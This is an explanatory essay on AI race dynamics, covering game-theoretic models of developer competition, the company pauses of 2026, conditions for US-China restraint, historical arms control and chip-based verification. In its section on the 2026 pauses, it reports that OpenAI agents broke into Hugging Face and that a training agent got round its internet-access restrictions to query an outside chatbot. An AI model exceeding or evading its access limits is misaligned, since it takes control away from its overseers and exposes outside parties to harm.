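With v = 0, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each developer does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (0.63 rather than 0.45) or fast (0.30 rather than 0.07). Both therefore go fast and get 0.30 each, although they would have got 0.45 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

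With v = 0.5, a developer does slightly better to be careful if its rival is careful, but better to be fast if its rival is fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating is risky for a player who doubts the others. Here a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be.

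As v rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at about 0.47 and stops being a stag hunt at about 0.70. When v is 0.8, a developer does best by taking care, whatever its rival does.

The remedies differ too. Two developers in a stag hunt may need only good evidence of each other's intentions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival will be careful still gains by speeding up, so cooperation requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of repeated dealings.

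Dislike is only one reason for v to be low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of whether states would choose a moratorium, combines how hostile the states are with how quickly winning gives one a military advantage. Two fairly friendly states could still fear a technology that let one dominate the other. Even bitter enemies may not care much who gets a slightly better tank first.

### Hostility, more teams and more information

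In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams of developers, each of which can choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team has the same enmity e towards the others, so a team values a rival's success at 1 − e, which is v in the earlier example.

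The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and those wins have become riskier, which costs ε ÷ n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

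s = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful if they are more hostile or more numerous. They are more careful if µ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
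|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, while adding teams usually increases it. However, if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams then cut back on safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

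Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the enmity between teams. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, again up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be careful when it knows it is far ahead, but will reduce safety if it knows a rival is just behind. In the two-team example, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race slightly more dangerous at maximum enmity than if each team knew only its own, but safer at half that enmity.

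### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team is sometimes lucky, and this changes what information does. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give a state with a given lead in performance a chance of winning equal to

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10.

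Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects in the model. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are nearly level and drop their precautions to get ahead. The second effect is larger only in a highly decisive race. In the main illustration, publishing is more dangerous than secrecy only when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

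Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Disclosure had the opposite effect with Sputnik, whose public success showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. They launched their own satellite four months later. Historical examples chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but the missile case at least shows that secrecy can be dangerous too.

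It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. A company's customers can switch to a better model next year, which makes an early lead less valuable. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance will see the race as far more decisive. That belief can be dangerous even if it is false. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may lead states to cut back on safety.

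### Safety advances that make developers bolder

Better safety methods can make a race worse. In the two-developer example with v = 0.5, suppose both developers are being careful. Researchers then find a method that lowers the risk of disaster from 30% to 25% when one developer is fast and from 40% to 33% when both are, but doesn't make careful work any safer. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 0.7125, more than the 0.675 from staying careful. This turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers speed up and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 33%.

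Developers may take more risks when a technology becomes safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. One 1975 study claimed that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the effect in a race between two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. Each state can use the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one numerical case, with fairly low enmity, both states can hold back from the most powerful version as long as each use carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, both always use it. Reducing the risk per use from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore raises the total risk, although further reductions lower it again.

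Hostility makes this less of a problem. If v were 0 in the two-developer example, both developers would already be going fast, so the new method would cut the risk from 40% to 33%. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is high, because states then use their most powerful technology anyway. They suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a safety result until the work has made the technology much safer.

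Risk compensation can occur even without a rival. The forum post *notes on risk compensation* models a single developer choosing how capable a system to build. The probability of survival is exp(−C ÷ S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. The developer's payoff after survival is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer does best by choosing C = S − k. If k is 1 and outsiders double S from 2 to 4, the developer triples C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

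The result depends on that particular formula. A commenter also raised a good objection to applying it to AI. Safety work can reduce developers' restraint only if they are holding back, and the commenter thought they were already going almost as fast as they could. The author agreed that this was probably true at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead.

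### Developers who fall behind

Stafford and colleagues also question whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. If enmity is high and the developer in second place has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on a system it does not yet understand. Catching up would let it reach the same performance more safely. If the developer is too far behind for cutting corners to help, it gives up, and the risk falls.

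An experiment offers some support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it also raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. People chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also when their opponent had just chosen it.

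The experimenters found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. The effect of being behind was statistically weaker than the effect of the opponent's last move. The players risked only their own payoff, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would behave if a mistake could ruin everyone.

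### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict for a race in which every developer knows how far along the others are, since the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

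OpenAI's behaviour fits the models of competition less well. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models. Its *Path to Astra* adds that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got round the restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

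A company has a private reason to fix a fault that lets an agent escape, because much of the immediate danger falls on the company itself, which faces investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. This can lead a company to stop on its own, which would not happen in a simple prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had a similar reason when it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after incidents involving its own models.

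The August pause lasted two weeks, and so short a delay does little harm to a leading company, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back for months while a rival overtook it. The September pause was a greater sacrifice because it had no end date. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The forum commenter thought this kind of restraint was missing. Under this condition, better safeguards would let training restart sooner. Whether an earlier restart raises the total risk depends on how much safer the safeguards make training.

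### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace the frontier.

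The companies thus accepted on their own the step that need not slow them down, and left the pace of development to a joint arrangement. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told interviewer Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, but that the companies' heads are interested only in steps that others also take.

Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma wants everyone to slow down, since that is better for it than everyone racing, but it would prefer to break the agreement afterwards. The endorsements therefore don't show that the companies are in a stag hunt and need only reassurance.

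Some companies may also think there is little to fear. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right that companies will stop when they see a problem, no common rule is needed. But one company's delay does not protect anyone from the other companies, and one large developer that refuses to slow down can be enough to make the rest doubt that restraint is worthwhile.

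Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from Amodei's proposal and model two firms that can each pause, race or choose a speed in between. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If that danger is low, two equally capable firms do not pace themselves permanently in any equilibrium of the model. Agreement on the size of the risk may therefore matter as much as goodwill.

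In his Hinton Lectures in November, Christiano argued that the risk of an AI takeover is very high. He puts it at something like 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed for a harder stop are in place. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself, and he stressed that no quantitative model supports any particular figure. Beliefs like his could change developers' incentives. In the two-developer example with v = 0, a developer that put the risk from a single fast developer above 50% would no longer gain by speeding up against a careful rival, though it would usually still speed up against a fast one.

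The US government has not imposed a common rule. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That same day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of development.

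Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. In his model, three companies compete for one commercial prize, and each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. They get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario. If the companies all had to follow the pace that was best for them jointly, this stage would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. A common rule that delayed them by at most a year would lower the chance from 75% to 47%.

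Audits reduce the risk less in the model. If every company had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, the companies would respond by raising the share they devote to making models more capable from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan also finds that when a single company slows to the best common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if the rule bound all three. One company's restraint achieves so little because the others can still win the prize. That reasoning depends much less on Gan's assumptions than the percentages do.

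Even a binding American rule would leave Chinese developers free to race. Washington announced an incident channel and an AI dialogue after the September summit with China, but these do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

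## When rival states can agree to restraint

No authority stands above the United States and China, so they will keep an agreement to slow AI only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, traced much of the success or failure of such agreements to shared interests, the importance of future dealings and the number of players. Later work on bargaining and inspection fills out the list. Restraint is most likely when:

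1. both sides fear the same loss;
2. few parties have to agree;
3. each side cares about its future dealings with the other;
4. each can see violations in time to respond, without giving away too many secrets;
5. they can divide the gains in a way that both accept;
6. their leaders can get consent at home.

### Why rivals might keep a bargain

In the earlier two-developer example, when losing was as bad as a disaster, each developer did better by going fast whatever its rival did. That reasoning assumes that they choose only once. Suppose instead that two states face the same choice every year. Each gets a reward R = 0.45 a year if both are careful and a punishment P = 0.30 if both are fast. A state that goes fast while the other is careful gets the temptation payoff T = 0.63. Both promise to be careful, and each will go fast for good once it detects the other cheating, but detection takes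 k years.

States also value next year's payoffs less than this year's. If the discount factor d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. Keeping the promise for ever is then worth

R + R × d + R × d² + … = R ÷ (1 − d)

A cheat gets T for k years and P in every later year, which is worth

[T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

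With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.18 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.55. If each state can detect cheating within a year, a discount factor of 0.55 is enough. If detection takes three years, the discount factor must be at least 0.82. Faster detection can therefore allow less patient states to agree to restraint.

The delay k has to include the time a government takes to respond. If officials discover a secret training run and then argue for two years about what to do, the cheating state gains as much as if they had discovered the run two years later. Some sceptics think such delays are normal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

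Restraint is easier to agree on when few states are involved, because two states can respond directly to each other's cheating. If one of ten states breaks an agreement and the others resume racing in response, they punish each other as well as the cheater, so the threat is less believable.

### If winning ends the game

The main objection to applying this reasoning to AI is that a state that gained lasting military dominance would no longer have reason to fear retaliation.

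The formula can be extended to show how serious this is. Suppose detection takes one year, and a year of secret work gives the cheat a chance w of permanent victory, worth 1 a year. In the years after its rival finds out, the cheat can expect, on average,

P + w × (1 − P)

instead of P. If w is 10%, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.55 to 0.69, and if w is 20%, it rises to 0.95. Above about 21%, cheating is better however patient the states are. The payoffs are invented, but the result shows that what matters is how far a cheat can get before its rival notices. If a year of secret work brings a 20% chance of victory at a steady rate, a month brings less than 2%.

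Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else of military value, two states could make a deal however decisive the weapon was. The honest state would know at once that its rival had started to cheat, and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This is a good answer to the objection in theory, but for AI it works only if the honest state can restart as fast as the cheat. A country that had dispersed its research teams and rented out its data centres would take months to restart.

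Even without cheating, the contest might end at a time that neither side controls. If both states knew the final year, both would cheat in that year because neither could be punished afterward. That would remove the reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the present. An unknown end date is less damaging because it works like extra impatience. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30% chance each year that the contest ends, the effective factor is about 0.67. That is high enough to sustain cooperation if detecting cheating takes one year, but too low if it takes two.

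### Agreeing on the terms

Two states may both want an agreement and still fail to choose one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts with this problem. In his model, two states choose between two deals, each better for one of them, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

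(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what one state gets each year from the deal it prefers, y is what it gets from the other deal, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement, and r is their discount rate. With x = 0.6, y = 0.4, c₁ = c₂ = 0.2 and r = 10%, the expected delay is 1.7 years. If r is 5%, the delay doubles to 3.3 years. Patient states find it easier to keep an agreement, but they find it harder to reach one because good terms will benefit them for longer. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

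Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, since the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. And if neither state believes the other will keep any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. One of them may accept terms it does not intend to keep.

Shifts in power also make agreement harder. A state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds that in this situation a longer time horizon can make war more likely, because the declining state has more to lose by waiting. With AI, both the United States and China could see themselves as the declining state. American officials may fear that China is catching up, while Chinese officials may fear that American companies will pull away once AI systems do much of the research.

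### Inspectors and secrets

To detect cheating, a state usually has to see inside its rival's facilities, where its inspectors may also learn other things. Coe and Vaynman treat this as the main reason arms control is rare. If inspectors see too much, their government may prefer to use what it has learned to attack or to win the arms race. Sometimes one side needs to see more to be reassured than the other can safely show, and then no deal is possible.

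Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

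Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after they came to see the risk to their secrets as mild. Three sets of cases cannot prove a general law, but their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries.

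According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive if a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell apart from civilian goods, and they are more dangerous to the inspected state if other secrets are kept in the same place. AI has something in common with both of their contrasting examples, warships and cyber weapons. Outsiders can find a data centre for frontier training because it is large and uses a great deal of electricity. But they cannot see from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and the building also holds model weights, research methods and perhaps military work. AI's civilian uses are also valuable, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Methods of checking what chips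 have done without revealing the model could make inspection less risky for the inspected state.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared fear is useful only if it gives each side a reason to act. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested when it does, using a game played by 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought, but lost about €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

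Some groups knew the exact threshold or loss. Others knew only a range, and a spinning wheel picked the value after the players had bought their chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

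The difference comes from the players' incentives. With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who buys none while the others buy their share saves €6 but loses €15.75, so cheating leaves that player worse off. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that nature itself enforces such an agreement. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, however, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. For a player facing a €15 loss, that reduction is worth €0.15. Adding the usual €0.05 per chip brings the total to €0.20, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player would like the others to buy more. Most players in the groups with an uncertain threshold bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

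Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but even modest uncertainty about the threshold did. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) repeated the experiment with narrower threshold ranges. Four of ten groups avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

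A warning may help if it is precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a ten-round game in which they could avoid disaster by contributing enough to reach an unknown threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, ten groups learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. If it had been $120, seven of these groups would have avoided disaster, compared with three of the ten that got no warning. That difference could be due to chance, although the warned groups contributed significantly more. A vaguer warning had little effect.

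AI is much closer to the case with an unknown threshold. Nobody can say how capable a system would have to be to escape control, and the answer probably depends on how good safety methods are by then. The experiment also leaves out the reward for being first, which gives states another reason to keep developing AI.

A large enough loss could still give rivals a reason for restraint. In the experiment, a selfish player would have bought the expensive chips in the uncertain range if the loss had been above €95. A government that thought it might lose its whole country could have a similar reason to accept some delay, even without knowing where the threshold was. But it would have to believe in the danger, and experts disagree about that.

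In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of the risk group of the international body against money laundering, proposes that states choose a line themselves. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI, and both sides would slow or pause specified work when the signs appear. This would give negotiators a definite target, which the students in the failed groups lacked. But nothing terrible happens to a state that goes slightly past an agreed line, so there is no natural deterrent to crossing it. Wagman accepts this, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply.

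### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons met some of the conditions and still failed. On 14 June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch told a UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his plan, an international authority would control uranium mining and the most dangerous nuclear plants, and its inspectors could go anywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

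An earlier American report had relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control, the reverse of the American order. The two sides were still arguing in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

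The problem with the Baruch Plan was how it divided the gains. People already feared the bomb, which had destroyed two cities, and only two states really mattered. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its weapons programme, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time and their knowledge for good. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls the American side of this bargain a "pinky promise". Inspection would also have exposed an unusually secretive state. Even a fairer offer might have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb.

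In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) review the years from 1944 to 1951 and find that radical plans for international control can attract broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Public endorsements of an AI agreement should therefore count for less than what governments give up to get one. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also notes that future technologies may not cause harm as visible as that of nuclear weapons before governments try to control them. The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming but did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima.

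### The Biological Weapons Convention

States agreed to ban biological weapons in a convention opened for signature in 1972, but they provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious, but outsiders began to grasp the programme's scale only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

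The American response doesn't fit the repeated game. The United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating in the 1980s but did not restart its own programme. It had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The convention therefore failed to restrain the only one of the two states that still wanted the weapons. The case also illustrates an implication of Fearon's model, that a state gives up little by signing a promise nobody can check.

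Diplomats later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would put defence and business secrets at risk and would still miss cheating. An AI company could object to foreign inspectors in its data centres for the same reasons. An AI laboratory, like a vaccine plant, can do dangerous work that looks much like its ordinary business.

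### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of the three agreements has worked with many parties. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the UN has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it originally covered.

Monitoring CFC emissions required countries to reveal almost no secrets, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that parties to the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so a country that expected the others to join was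 better off joining too. Poorer countries got more time to switch and, from 1990, money towards the cost.

Above all, companies could make substitutes for CFCs. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, but resumed it as limits approached. The prospect of an agreement therefore encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which made it cheaper for countries to agree to further cuts. Many of the substitutes warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

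Differential technological development can help rival states cooperate by reducing the temptation to cheat. In the repeated game, suppose a protective technology lowers this temptation, T, from 0.63 to 0.50. The right-hand side of the condition then falls from 0.55 to 0.25. With a three-year delay in detection, states need a discount factor of only 0.63 instead of 0.82. A country that pays for a good substitute therefore makes it easier for its rivals to keep a promise of restraint, even if those rivals care nothing for the public good.

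Good substitutes for frontier AI are scarce, so defensive technologies may be more useful. If banks and power companies have fixed the security flaws in their software, a state gains less from secretly training a better hacking model. Such defences would do much less to reduce a state's incentive to build a system that it expected to make it superior in every field.

### The United States and China in late 2026

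The small number of parties currently favours agreement, but that number may grow as capabilities get cheaper and spread through open-weight models. An agreement about who trains the next frontier model needs few signatories, while one about a capability that is already widespread might need dozens.

The incident channel that the two governments agreed on after their September summit reflects some shared fear that a runaway agent could shut down hospitals or disturb their control of nuclear weapons. That fear is a good reason to have a hotline but much too weak a reason to stop racing, because a government can fear accidents and still think that losing to its rival would be worse. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he thinks so.

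Whether the future matters enough is harder to judge. Both countries have nuclear weapons, trade heavily with each other and expect to deal with each other for decades. A state caught cheating on an AI agreement could therefore face punishment in other areas, such as tariffs. But some people in both countries may expect superintelligence to settle the rivalry within a few years. Axelrod and Keohane think perceptions are often decisive, so a mistaken belief in a quick and final victory would damage cooperation as much as a correct one.

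The division of gains looks like the hardest condition to meet. An equal freeze would preserve the American lead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved America's nuclear knowledge. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. China therefore has reason to hold out for better terms, such as access to advanced chips. Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to the same report. Fearon's model suggests a long delay before any agreement, though new accidents would shorten it if they made both sides see greater harm in going without one.

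Domestic support for an agreement is weak in Washington and hard to observe in Beijing. Some American companies have called for a slower pace, which may make an agreement easier for politicians to support, though a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A later president can abandon anything less formal, as Trump did in 2018 with his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran. But New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A refusal in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to 2029, when the United States will have a new president.

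Neither country can yet check what the other is training, because satellites can find a large data centre but the two governments have no agreed way to learn what happens inside it. Even for the incident channel, the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He may well be right about 2026, since a government that cannot detect cheating has little reason to negotiate limits. Engineers can also do more to improve detection than any other condition for agreement, and they can work on it before the politicians are ready.

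## Verifying limits on AI development

Two governments that agree to limit AI might cap the number of AI chips each may hold, ban training runs above a certain size, forbid some uses of finished models, or require safety tests before a model goes into service. Inspectors could count chips much as earlier inspectors counted missiles. The other limits are harder to check because they depend on what happens inside a data centre.

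Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

1. the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims;
2. those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as passing a safety test;
3. known data centres did no work beyond what their owners declared;
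4. nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Success on three of these does little good if the fourth fails, because anyone trying to cheat would exploit the weakest. Even success on all four shows only that a developer followed the rule. Baker and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether the rule makes anyone safer.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

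Developers need algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and frontier training needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity.

AI chips also come from very few factories. TSMC, the main manufacturer, also does most of the specialised packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors at these plants could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

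Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch has located the facilities that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

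Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres, partly because separate data centres can increasingly work together as one. Gaming hardware is a gap in this approach. The best gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but a rule that covered them would extend to computers in people's homes.

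### How large a facility inspectors must find

The number of chips in a training run depends on its size, the speed of each chip, how busy the chips are and how long the run lasts:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 1 kW of power per chip.

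| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | about 160,000 | 160 MW |

By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 were close to the size in the last row. Newer chips do more work per watt, so each run now fits in a smaller building than the table suggests.

Satellites can find the largest of these sites. A 10 MW data centre needs rows of cooling towers or big chillers that look odd beside a fairly small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits into a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. They warn that the 10 MW limit comes from this single analysis, and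 that intelligence agencies may do better. They think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

There are also more candidates among smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

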